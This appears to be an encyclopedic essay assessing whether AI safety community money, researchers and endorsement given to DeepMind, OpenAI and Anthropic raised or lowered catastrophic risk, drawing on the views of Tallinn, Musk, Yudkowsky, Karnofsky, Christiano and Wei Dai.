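# Did the AI safety community's support for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic raise or lower catastrophic risk?

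## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer?

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, donors, forums and charities that began working on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence in the 2000s. Catastrophic risk means the chance that advanced AI kills a large share of humanity or permanently takes control from it. Members of this network helped to start, fund, staff and promote DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are now frontier labs, companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The community has argued for years over whether its help made a catastrophe more or less likely.

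People who warned that AI could end humanity helped create the companies that now build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute was among the first to work on the risk of human extinction from AI. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, an academic chapter on the history of the field, Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the institute's main donor, Peter Thiel. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two researchers prominent in the safety community, attended OpenAI's founding dinner, and each led its safety team for a time. Amodei later left and co-founded Anthropic.

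Many of them saw no contradiction in this. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the reasoning. If many companies or governments race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI more capable than people at any cognitive task, none of them will have much time for long-term safety. A single team with a clear lead could study the problem at its own pace and hold its system back until it was confident the system was safe. A campaign to shame AI companies would do the most damage to those most sensitive to shame, which the essay took to include DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Campos and Schiff report that others in the community reply that these same companies have done the most to speed up AI, and doubt that the labs' safety research makes up for it.

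### The safety community

Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to bring about AGI sooner. In 2005 it turned to the dangers of AGI instead. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, brought the same concerns into academia. The rationalists, a subculture devoted to better reasoning, grew up around MIRI and meet on the blog LessWrong. During the 2010s effective altruists, who try to work out how money and careers can do the most good, became the dominant influence on the field's funding. Their largest funder, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), had given $330 million to work on AI risk by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff. AI ethics, which deals mostly with bias, transparency and power, is a related but separate movement with its own institutions.

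Members of the community always disagreed about the labs. MIRI and the Oxford institute thought giving an AGI human values would be extremely hard, and they expected AI to leap ahead suddenly at some point. Amodei, Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, expected slower, steadier progress and thought the technical problems would be easier to solve. Their view made it sensible to work close to industry, where the best models were, and it set much of the field's direction from about 2015.

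The people who gave support and those who received it also overlap. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a 2026 post by a Coefficient Giving staff member, lists Anthropic's safety teams among the larger organisations that employ people to work on AI safety, alongside a British government institute and independent groups such as METR and Redwood. "The community's support" is shorthand for many separate choices, some of them made by people who then went to work for the company they had supported.

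### The three labs

DeepMind began as a start-up in 2010 and was the first AI company with the stated mission of developing AGI. It now belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. In August 2026 its co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, reporting to Alphabet's chief executive. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that the next flagship model was running months late at the time and that senior researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic.

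OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to advance a stated mission as well as its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors. At the time of the change, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. A November 2026 funding round raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026).

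Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five others founded Anthropic in 2021, and the seven still control 50.1% of the shareholder votes. The company went public on November 19, 2026, and a day later it was worth about $1.1 trillion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*). According to Anthropic's prospectus, Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owns all of DeepMind.

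These sums are far larger than anything the safety community gave. OpenAI's November 2026 round alone was more than thirty times what Open Philanthropy had spent on the whole field by 2023. If the early support mattered, it was because the labs were small at the time or because it brought something ordinary investors did not.

### Money, people and endorsement

Support came in three forms: money, people and endorsement. Money includes grants, which give the funder no shares, and investments, which do. People means the researchers, engineers and managers who joined a lab because they hoped to make AI safer, or because someone in the community told them a job there was a good way to do so. Endorsement includes introducing the labs to investors, praising them publicly, giving careers advice that favoured them, and often refraining from criticising them.

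Support through silence is easy to overlook. *What just happened?*, a critical history of alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend), recounts its author's embarrassing discovery that they had strongly downvoted a forum post on OpenAI's role years earlier. The author thought they had probably feared that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. One such vote changes little, but many could make a lab look like a more respectable employer than it would have after open argument.

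Money, people and endorsement are each hard to judge for a different reason. Money is the easiest of the three to replace, because one donor's dollar buys as much computing power as another's, but the conditions a donor attaches may be harder to replace. People's work can serve both safety and capabilities. *What just happened?* is largely about how research done in the name of alignment came to boost model capabilities at all three labs, yet even it does not claim to be confident that the speed-up was bad for the world. Endorsement leaves the least evidence, since there is no record of which engineers would have gone elsewhere if LessWrong had been hostile to OpenAI from the start.

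### Four questions that run together

Arguments about the labs tend to mix up four questions:

- Was a particular decision reasonable when someone made it?
- Did that decision turn out well?
- Was the whole policy of helping the labs a good one?
- Should the community go on supporting them now?

People argue most about Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. In 2023 OpenAI announced that it would devote 20% of its computing power to alignment over four years. A commenter in the forum thread *What did AI Safety’s specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* concluded that the grant had paid off, at least on the face of it. Someone replied that a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power would be a tiny fraction of what it had by 2027. Another participant had estimated how much safety-minded staff might have sped OpenAI up, and said that if the estimate was anywhere near right, the grant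 looked even worse than before.

All of them were judging by results (or, in the case of the 20%, by a promise of results). Results are weak evidence of whether the grant was sensible at the time, since nobody at Open Philanthropy could have known of an announcement still years away. Foresight and good faith are relevant to how much blame a donor deserves, but not to whether the risk went up.

The results of early support do not settle whether to help the labs now, either. In 2026 the labs can raise billions from investors with no interest in catastrophic risk, so one more recruit or donor probably changes the pace of AI far less than an early one did. Someone can consistently regret the early help and still favour working with the labs today, or think the early help did good but should now stop.

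Whether support raised or lowered catastrophic risk is a question about outcomes, both of particular decisions and of the policy as a whole. Adding up the effects of individual decisions will not give the effect of the policy. If ten donors each offer a start-up all the money it needs, the company will still open if any one of them withdraws, so no single offer seems to make a difference, even though the company might never open if all ten withdrew.

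### The sum

Suppose a builder is putting a new road through a village, and a resident who fears accidents lends him money on condition that he adds a pedestrian crossing. Without her loan, he would have borrowed from a bank, opened the road three months later and left out the crossing. The counterfactual is what would have happened had she not helped. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have supplied the same thing. Her money was highly replaceable, but her condition was not, because the bank would not have asked for a crossing. The acceleration is how much sooner the road opened because of her loan, here three months.

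The net effect is the benefits minus the harms, which here means accidents prevented minus accidents caused. If the road causes two accidents a month, opening it early adds six. If the crossing prevents one accident a year, it offsets those six after six years, and after that the loan reduces the total. But suppose the county would have ordered a crossing anyway, one year after the road opened. Then her condition prevented only one accident, and the loan caused a net five extra accidents.

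Campos and Schiff apply the same logic to research. If Alice wins a grant, the grant's impact is the difference between what her field achieves with her work and what it would have achieved without it. If ten other teams are pursuing the same idea, that difference may be close to zero.

For the labs, the calculation in words is:

> net effect on risk = (risk added by faster progress + risk added by fiercer rivalry) − (risk removed by safety work + risk removed by influence)

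Each term in the sum is a difference from what would have happened without the community's support, and a positive total means that the support raised the risk. Faster progress adds risk if it leaves researchers and governments less time to prepare. Fiercer rivalry adds risk through race dynamics, the pressure on developers to be less cautious in order to keep up with each other. Safety research that the labs did and others would not have done lowers the total, as does any influence the community gained over the labs' decisions, governments and public opinion. New medicines, lost jobs and the founders' fortunes count only to the extent that they change the chance of catastrophe.

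Any of these terms can shrink if others would have provided the same support anyway, and much of the dispute is about which ones do. Critics of the OpenAI grant say that it contributed substantially to the company's success and so to faster AI. Its defenders answer that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere or a little earlier, while the grant may have given the donor a say in how the company treated safety. The defence needs both claims, because if the money was replaceable but the donor's say had no effect, the grant did little harm and little good.

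An answer also needs to attribute harms and benefits to the community by the same rule. A critic who blames the community for everything the labs have done, because it helped found them, must also credit it with the labs' safety research and with the attention their executives' warnings brought to AI risk. A defender who thinks the labs would have arisen anyway cannot credit the community with all of that research.

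The answer also depends on the counterfactual. The community chose whether to help the labs, so the relevant comparison is with a world in which it refused. That world might still contain DeepMind with a different first investor, or another company in DeepMind's place. One writer quoted in the forum post *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* instead compared the present with a world without the labs. The writer, who admitted to a good deal of uncertainty, held that the community had played a substantial part in founding all three and said they would "feel better about a world where none of these would exist".

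The effect of this support on catastrophic risk can't be measured directly. Campos and Schiff point out that environmental campaigners can track water quality or carbon dioxide, whereas human extinction would happen only once and leave nobody to learn from it. If no catastrophe comes, it will still be hard to say which precaution, if any, prevented one. Funders rely on indirect signs, such as the quality of a lab's safety research or the sincerity of its leaders, and people who expect AI to develop in different ways interpret those signs differently. An answer therefore has to estimate whether the support raised or lowered risk overall, and roughly by how much, and state which assumptions would reverse that conclusion.

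Some critics of the safety community reject the premise because they regard catastrophic risk from AI as speculation. Anyone who puts that risk near zero will see the labs as ordinary technology companies and conclude that the community's support for them did little to raise or lower it.

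## What did the safety community give each lab?

The community's support grew from one lab to the next. The community introduced DeepMind to its first investor and later provided a director, whose fund ended up with about 1% of the shares. It gave OpenAI a $30 million grant, and several well-known safety researchers worked there. Anthropic raised most of its first $704 million from people who belonged to the community or gave heavily to its causes.

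The public record is uneven. Open Philanthropy published the terms of its grant to OpenAI and its reasons for making it. Anthropic published the names of its early investors but not how much each invested. DeepMind was a small private company in its first years, and much of its early history comes from what the people involved remember.

### DeepMind

In 2010 two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, went to the United States to look for seed capital. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on AI. According to *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Millicosm about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky there, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Peter Thiel. Keach Hagey also credits Yudkowsky with the introduction in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam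 Altman. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, has a shorter version in which Hassabis met Thiel at the conference, which Yudkowsky hosted and Thiel funded, and won his backing.

It is unclear how much of Thiel's investment to attribute to the safety community. He had already given the community money, but fear of AI does not seem to have drawn him to DeepMind. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's history, Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because so few other people would have. By late 2012 he had decided against investing more because DeepMind had become too expensive and, in his view, too mainstream. The simplest way to divide the credit is to give the community credit for the introduction and Thiel credit for the money.

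Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, is a clearer case. He invested in AI companies because he thought the technology was a threat. He was sceptical at first, but Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* traces his change of mind to March 2009, when he spent four hours with Yudkowsky at a restaurant in San Francisco's airport. Tallinn later invested more than $100 million in more than 100 start-ups. He told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", meaning that a worried investor in a lab was better than an indifferent one. He was an early backer of DeepMind and sat on its board.

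Tallinn says that his fund took no part in DeepMind's first main investment round, Series A, but joined Series B and Series C and ended up with about 1% of the company. On paper, the safety community's best-known investor in DeepMind was therefore a minor shareholder who arrived after the company was already running. Tallinn has corrected the impression, given by some forum posts, that he and Thiel funded DeepMind together from the start.

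DeepMind had enough money at first but gradually ran short, and Hassabis disliked the time and effort that fundraising took. In 2014 he and his co-founders sold the company to Google. After that, DeepMind no longer needed donors or small investors, and the community could offer it only people and approval, which it continued to provide. In 2017 Open Philanthropy considered DeepMind and OpenAI the two organisations in the industry most worth getting close to.

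### OpenAI

OpenAI's links with the community go back to a conference held before the company existed. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity Tallinn had co-founded, invited leading AI researchers to Puerto Rico to meet people who worried about where the field was heading. Elon Musk attended, and that month he pledged $10 million to the institute for research on AI safety. The pledge paid for grants to outside researchers and was separate from his later support for OpenAI. The conference gave OpenAI no money, but it helped make the safety of advanced AI a subject that prominent researchers and rich technologists could discuss in public. Musk helped found OpenAI eleven months later.

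OpenAI launched in December 2015 with $1 billion in pledges from donors including Musk, Altman, Thiel, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Amazon's cloud business. It received far less. In 2024, during a legal fight with Musk, OpenAI said the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from everyone else. Tallinn gave nothing, though according to Semafor he offered to fund safety research at OpenAI and met regularly with Dario Amodei and others there.

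The community's main financial contribution came from Open Philanthropy, which announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI in March 2017, spread evenly over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). OpenAI had first approached it about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy offered general support, which a recipient can spend on anything. Most of OpenAI's work at the time aimed to advance the state of the art, so in practice the grant could pay for more capable AI as well as safer AI.

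Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board as part of the grant. He and one other director were to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Karnofsky planned to visit the office about once a week and expected to argue for alignment research, serious analysis of the policy problems AI might cause, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also thought it could strengthen OpenAI's connections with groups focused on AI risk, such as the Future of Humanity Institute, another Open Philanthropy grantee.

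Open Philanthropy said it wanted a relationship with OpenAI more than the research its grant would fund. The case for the grant, it wrote, "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It was looking for organisations that were openly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the field and employed top researchers. Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly met these criteria. Vicarious might have, but it disclosed too little about its work for Open Philanthropy to be confident. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on safety. It also expected close involvement to teach it about the field, help it get to know leading researchers and make safety research a more respectable career.

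The grant was also an endorsement from the field's largest donor, and so a good reference for a fifteen-month-old organisation that wanted to hire people who worried about AI. Open Philanthropy wrote that OpenAI's leaders appeared "highly value-aligned with us". It mentioned one disagreement, which was about distributing AI widely. OpenAI had stressed this when it launched, but Open Philanthropy thought it might be dangerous if some breakthroughs needed to stay secret. By 2017 OpenAI had published material closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and Open Philanthropy knew of no remaining clear disagreement.

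Open Philanthropy had close ties to OpenAI. Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it announced the grant, and also disclosed that OpenAI's staff had reviewed the announcement before publication.

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was much more than it had given to any other group working on AI risk. By Campos and Schiff's count, the grant made up about an eleventh of all the funder's spending on AI risk up to 2023. It was also a little over a fifth of the roughly $135 million in total donations that OpenAI says its nonprofit received. Counting donations from Musk, who shared many of the safety community's fears, would bring the community's share to about half. Open Philanthropy said it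 was comfortable with the proportion of OpenAI's funding it was providing because OpenAI had significant income from elsewhere. The grant gave Open Philanthropy no claim on the gain when OpenAI's value soared years later, although some people call it an investment.

The researchers may have mattered more than the money. According to people who spoke to Semafor, Amodei, who had worked on AI at Google, became a key figure in OpenAI's direction and pushed forward the large language models that led to ChatGPT. Much the same group of people did both the safety work and the work that made the models more capable. When Amodei and his colleagues left to start Anthropic, they listed their earlier work, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research agenda for the field, and a method for training AI on human preferences. The list also includes GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model,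 and scaling laws, the measured patterns that predict how a model improves with more data, computing power and parameters.

### Anthropic

Tallinn, who had met Amodei through MIRI, contacted him as soon as he heard Amodei was leaving OpenAI. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that Amodei and others were leaving partly because they did not believe OpenAI was focused enough on safety. Anthropic started work at the beginning of 2021. It announced its first round of funding that May, which an EA Forum entry mistakenly gives as its founding date.

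Tallinn led that round, which raised $124 million, but not all of the money came from him or from the safety community. Anthropic (2021) listed the other investors as Dustin Moskovitz, James McClave, Eric Schmidt, the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Polaris Ventures) and unnamed "others". Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the main source of Open Philanthropy's money, but the announcement listed him by name and did not mention Open Philanthropy. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, came from the technology industry rather than the safety community.

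Tallinn thinks Anthropic's founders could have raised the money elsewhere, but began with investors like these because they did not want venture capitalists' interest in profit to play a big part in their early strategy. He suggests that having investors who shared their concerns may also have helped the founders recruit their first staff, though he is unsure. If it did, Anthropic benefited from the investors' names as well as their money.

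Wei Dai, another potential investor and a longtime participant in the community's debates, turned Anthropic down. He says he mainly wanted to avoid signalling approval of its plans and its views on safety, and also did not want a financial stake to bias what he thought and said about the company. Tallinn says the risk of signalling approval made him hesitate too, and that he discussed the investment with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI around that time.

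FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, invested in Anthropic's second round, about a year after the first. Accounts of the company's origins often wrongly place it in the first round. Bankman-Fried was one of effective altruism's biggest donors at the time; FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Anthropic said that he led the $580 million round, and that two of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also took part. Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. The company did not name Moskovitz or Schmidt this time.

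Tallinn puts FTX's share of the second round at $500 million, all of it in non-voting shares, which rise in value with the company but normally give their owner no vote on its directors. FTX supplied about 86% of that round, and about 71% of the $704 million Anthropic raised in its first two rounds, without the votes that usually come with such a large investment. Anthropic had been running for more than a year and had a team of around 40 when FTX's money arrived, so the mistake about dates wrongly makes FTX look like a founding backer.

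Commercial investors soon became Anthropic's main funders. Google had invested $300 million by the spring of 2023. With the next round, Series C, Anthropic gave a board seat to Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital. By the time it filed to go public in October 2026, Anthropic had raised $141 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The first two rounds made up half a percent of that total, but they were nearly all the outside money Anthropic had in its first two years, when it was hiring its core staff and training its first models.

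Most of Anthropic's early staff came from OpenAI. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* reported at least eleven, including OpenAI's vice president of research, Dario Amodei, and its vice president of safety and policy, Daniela Amodei. Some accounts give seven departures instead of eleven because seven of Anthropic's people have the title of co-founder. Not everyone who left OpenAI for Anthropic belonged to the safety community, and some of those who did had joined it through their work at OpenAI. Anthropic's hiring from OpenAI was partly a transfer between two labs that the community had helped.

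Other recruits came directly from the community's institutions. Joe Carlsmith had worked full-time at Open Philanthropy since the start of 2019 and came to lead the team that examined the beliefs behind its spending, including how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the document that sets out how it should behave. Tallinn did not take a seat on the board himself but argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy, because he wanted a director who shared his worries.

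### Career advice

80,000 Hours has directed people towards the labs more openly than any other organisation. The charity grew out of effective altruism and advises people on how to do good with their careers. It publishes long reviews of career paths, interviews researchers on its podcast, gives one-to-one advice and runs a job board. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

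80,000 Hours' advice on working at leading AI labs has always come with warnings. The first version, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* (June 2023), called such work "an important career option to consider". It said that many roles had a high potential to reduce the risks from AI, but that some could do substantial harm and readers should probably avoid some roles. It listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance as one of the advantages.

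A year later, Koehler (2024) introduced a revised version on the EA Forum and explained that events since the first version had made 80,000 Hours more concerned about working at these companies. OpenAI's board had fired Altman and then lost the struggle that followed, and several senior safety staff had resigned. The text still on the site in September 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), gives its recommendation as "it's complicated". It says that "some" roles have a high potential for good, whereas the first version said "many". It no longer lists the chance to shape governance as an advantage, and it says that wanting to influence a company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to join.

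80,000 Hours's current advice on working at the labs depends heavily on the job. It says that some roles are probably among the highest-impact jobs available to people who suit them. These are roles in technical safety research, governance and safety policy, and information security, which includes protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft. It thinks the great majority of jobs at the labs mainly speed up AI, including research to make models more powerful, sales, marketing, fundraising, human resources and operations. It recommends "steering clear" of these jobs unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership and structure enough to feel very good about helping it succeed. It also tells people who join a lab to keep friends outside the company and be ready to quit.

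Other parts of the 80,000 Hours site gave a warmer impression of Anthropic than the article does. In October 2026 the site's archive still filed material on the company under the heading "Top-recommended organisations". A heading in an archive is weaker evidence of the charity's views than an article its staff have revised, and the same archive lists an October 2026 podcast episode urging staff at frontier AI companies to reassess their work.

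The job board has also moved further towards AI. In July 2026 it stopped listing mid-level and senior jobs in fields such as global health, animal welfare and climate change. 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) explains that AI had advanced faster than the writer expected that year, which made work on its effects far more valuable by comparison. The change favours many kinds of AI work, including work on biological risks that AI could make worse, rather than the labs in particular.

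It is hard to tell how many people the labs gained from this. The career review does not give a number, and many of its readers would have considered a lab anyway because the pay is high and the work is prestigious. Some may have read the warnings and gone elsewhere.

The table lists the main contributions. Early funding means share purchases in DeepMind, donations to OpenAI's nonprofit, and Anthropic's first two investment rounds.

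| Lab | Money | People | Endorsement | Share of early funding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind | Tallinn's fund invested in the second and third rounds; Thiel invested in 2010 after Yudkowsky's introduction | Tallinn on the board | Yudkowsky's introduction; Open Philanthropy's favourable assessment in 2017 | About 1% of the shares for Tallinn's fund; Thiel was the first investor |
| OpenAI | $30 million from Open Philanthropy, over three years from 2017 | Amodei and Christiano among the researchers; Karnofsky on the board | Open Philanthropy's published case for the grant; qualified career advice from 80,000 Hours | A little over a fifth of about $135 million in donations, or about half with Musk's |
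| Anthropic | Part of the $124 million first round in 2021; $500 million from FTX in the second, plus part of the other $80 million | Safety researchers from OpenAI; later recruits such as Carlsmith | Tallinn and Moskovitz as named investors; a place under "Top-recommended organisations" at 80,000 Hours | At least 71% of the first $704 million, counting FTX |

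## Which supporters regret it, and what exactly do they regret?

Few of the people who helped the labs have said publicly that they wish they hadn't. Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk have come closest. Tallinn is disappointed in what his investments achieved but doubts that refusing would have been better. Musk says he sped AI up by accident, and he has since started his own AI company. Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano have defended what they did. Wei Dai, who turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, is content with that decision.

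Supporters who express regret may mean that they wish they hadn't helped the labs, that helping was sensible but turned out badly, or that what bothers them most is that the labs stopped listening to them once they were up and running. Most of their statements are closer to the second or third meaning, though critics of the labs often quote them as admissions that the support was a mistake.

### Jaan Tallinn

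In April 2023 Tallinn told Semafor that "Plan A failed", meaning his attempt to steer AI companies by investing in them. His charity, the Future of Life Institute, had recently published an open letter asking AI developers to pause for six months, and Anthropic and the other labs he had funded did not sign it. Tallinn complained that the labs were concerned in private but publicly reluctant to do anything about it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company has a policy of not signing petitions.

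Tallinn had mixed feelings about Anthropic's existence, too. He thought it was great to have a lab focused on safety, and he considered Anthropic far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen. But he also said "this is proliferation", because one more competitor might speed up all the others. He was unsure whether Anthropic, or anyone else, should be building such AI systems, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train new models.

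In 2023 he mainly regretted how little control he had over the labs. He had hoped that being an early and friendly investor would give him some influence, but the labs ignored the first big public request his own charity made of them. He did not say that investing was a mistake.

Two years later, critics on LessWrong asked Tallinn about the investment. He said of a world in which he had declined to invest, "i don't see it being obviously better", though he allowed that a difference might still emerge. He thought venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic anyway. He said his policy was roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He added that his donations matter most if AI advances quickly, which is also when his shares should do best. But he conceded that shares in a private company are hard to sell, so the money may come too late to help if dangerous AI arrives very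 soon.

Tallinn also accepted part of the criticism. He agreed that it was fair to judge him by the policy he and similar investors were all following, as well as by his own investment. Dai, whose refusal had prompted the remark, didn't find this reasoning very helpful. He thought people differ so much in their ethics, appetite for risk and opinions about AI that one person's choice is barely connected to anyone else's.

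By April 2026 Tallinn expected to have even less influence. He said on the podcast Manifold that he doesn't think he can make a lab do something it doesn't want to do. He said he had refused a seat on Anthropic's board because it would have conflicted with his work at the Future of Life Institute, and that each stakeholder had less of a voice as the board grew. He praised Anthropic for delaying the release of Mythos, its most capable model at the time, but said he had played no direct part in the decision.

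In the same interview, Tallinn said that "sign uncertainties are everywhere", meaning that it is much easier to be sure of having an effect than to be sure the effect is good. His example was technical safety research, much of which had also helped make AI more capable. Tallinn, who had backed both DeepMind and one of the rivals that later caught up with it, also said that Demis Hassabis's original strategy of building a lead and then using it to work on safety had failed. He said this became impossible once OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI existed, all roughly level with one another.

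These statements are more compatible than they first appear, because an investment can fail to do the good its owner hoped for without making anything worse. That is roughly what Tallinn believes about his investment in Anthropic. He has consistently been pessimistic about his influence and unsure whether the investment did harm.

### Elon Musk

In July 2026 Musk told The Economist that he had meant OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which he thought had something close to a monopoly on AI. Anthropic had since split off from OpenAI and, in his view, become the leader in the field. According to a transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he said these events had "accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention".

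He clearly admits that this was not the outcome he wanted, but he doesn't seem very sorry about it. He said that all roads seemed to lead to faster AI, so one could either be sad about it or join in. He thought that perhaps nobody should press a button to stop AI even if one existed, because the most likely result of carrying on was abundance for everyone. When the interviewer reminded him that he had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%, he said the risk was still not zero but that he had decided to look on the bright side. Fortune's *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models* (2026) reports that the most immediate step he proposed was for the leading companies to hold a call every few weeks about safety and security.

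His two claims are also hard to reconcile. If every option led to faster AI, OpenAI may have changed who built powerful AI first without much changing the date. But if founding OpenAI brought powerful AI forward, then at least one option was slower, and he chose not to take it. He did not estimate how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of OpenAI.

Musk also had reasons to describe OpenAI as a plan that went wrong. He had sued OpenAI, Altman, Microsoft and others for $150 billion. In May 2026, a jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reported that he intended to appeal. It also reported that he spoke warmly of Anthropic, whose founders he said had left OpenAI because they lost trust in its leadership. Someone in his position would probably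 say that OpenAI had betrayed its purpose even if founding it had not raised catastrophic risk.

### Eliezer Yudkowsky

In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that nothing else the people involved had done in their lives could compare in importance. He later explained in an interview that the 2015 conference on AI risk had raised his hopes that powerful people would take the danger seriously, but it led to OpenAI, which promised to share AI openly. The founders feared that a secretive elite would get hold of AI, but Yudkowsky thought the real problem was that nobody knew how to build it safely.

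Yudkowsky's attacks on OpenAI are judgements on other people's actions, since he neither founded nor funded it. His best-known contribution to a frontier lab was introducing DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, and the attacks don't show whether he regrets that. One member of the community argued in 2021 that if Yudkowsky was right about OpenAI, the people who made AI safety popular had done more harm than good, even if they had nothing to do with OpenAI's launch. By that reasoning Yudkowsky would share the blame, since he did more than almost anyone to spread the idea that advanced AI was dangerous and important.

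He has also rejected the main reason for helping one lab rather than another. Windows Central's *Experts are warning of AI's existential risks* quotes him saying that OpenAI's management is noticeably worse than the rest and some of Anthropic's employees are noticeably better, but that "none of this makes a difference". He wants the law to shut down all the labs. If he is right, the money and careers spent on making one lab more careful than its rivals achieved very little.

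### People who stand by their support

Karnofsky defended Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in a January 2023 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. He agreed that faster progress is bad if nothing else changes, but said OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably much more interested in the risks of advanced AI than the company that would have existed in its place. He also thought the grant should be considered separately, because much of its purpose was to give Open Philanthropy a part in OpenAI's early decisions.

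Karnofsky's overall verdict on the grant is often misquoted because the podcast's transcript garbles it. In the transcript, he says that he *doesn't* look back on the grant "as one of the better grants we've made, not one of the worse ones". One forum reader concluded that he was very uncertain about the grant. But the two halves of the sentence contradict each other, so "don't" is probably a slip, his own or the transcriber's, and he meant that the grant was one of the better ones. He had just said that he didn't accept it as an example of a grant that did more harm than good, though he added "but I don't know".

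Karnofsky probably gave this defence before ChatGPT made OpenAI famous, and certainly before OpenAI's board fired Altman. He spoke of Sam Bankman-Fried as a billionaire who was still giving money away, which suggests that the conversation took place before FTX collapsed in November 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of that month.

In the forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, said critics were mistaken to think that the grant had helped bring OpenAI into existence. He remembered Altman being relaxed about the money and offering Open Philanthropy a chance to join in, without pressing for it. Moskovitz said Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to show what difference any one director makes.

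Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, was more troubled. In a 2021 interview, he said that the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen thought one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' worries about AI had been the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger said that well-meant warnings could have done harm in this way, and that he hadn't seen the community grapple much with that possibility. He didn't say that Nielsen was right or that the result was clearly bad.

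Christiano worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model towards answers people rate highly. ChatGPT's success drew much attention to the method, and some in the community blamed it for making AI more useful and so more profitable. In early 2023 Christiano wrote that he still stood behind his reasons for the work. He thought researchers needed to get simple alignment methods working before they could make much progress on harder problems, and that the benefits outweighed a modest speed-up in AI development.

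The safety researcher Andrew Critch went further a few months later. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), he called OpenAI on balance a good influence on extinction risk, mainly because its products were useful enough for people to take seriously and had flaws that showed what could go wrong. He thought the products had given the public something concrete to argue about. He was defending the outcome, and his defence depends on the same public excitement about AI that others consider OpenAI's greatest harm.

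### Wei Dai

Anthropic invited Dai to invest in its first round, at a valuation of about $1 billion. He noticed that the company had approached several rationalists and effective altruists, and suspected it wanted their implicit endorsement. He was unwilling to give his.

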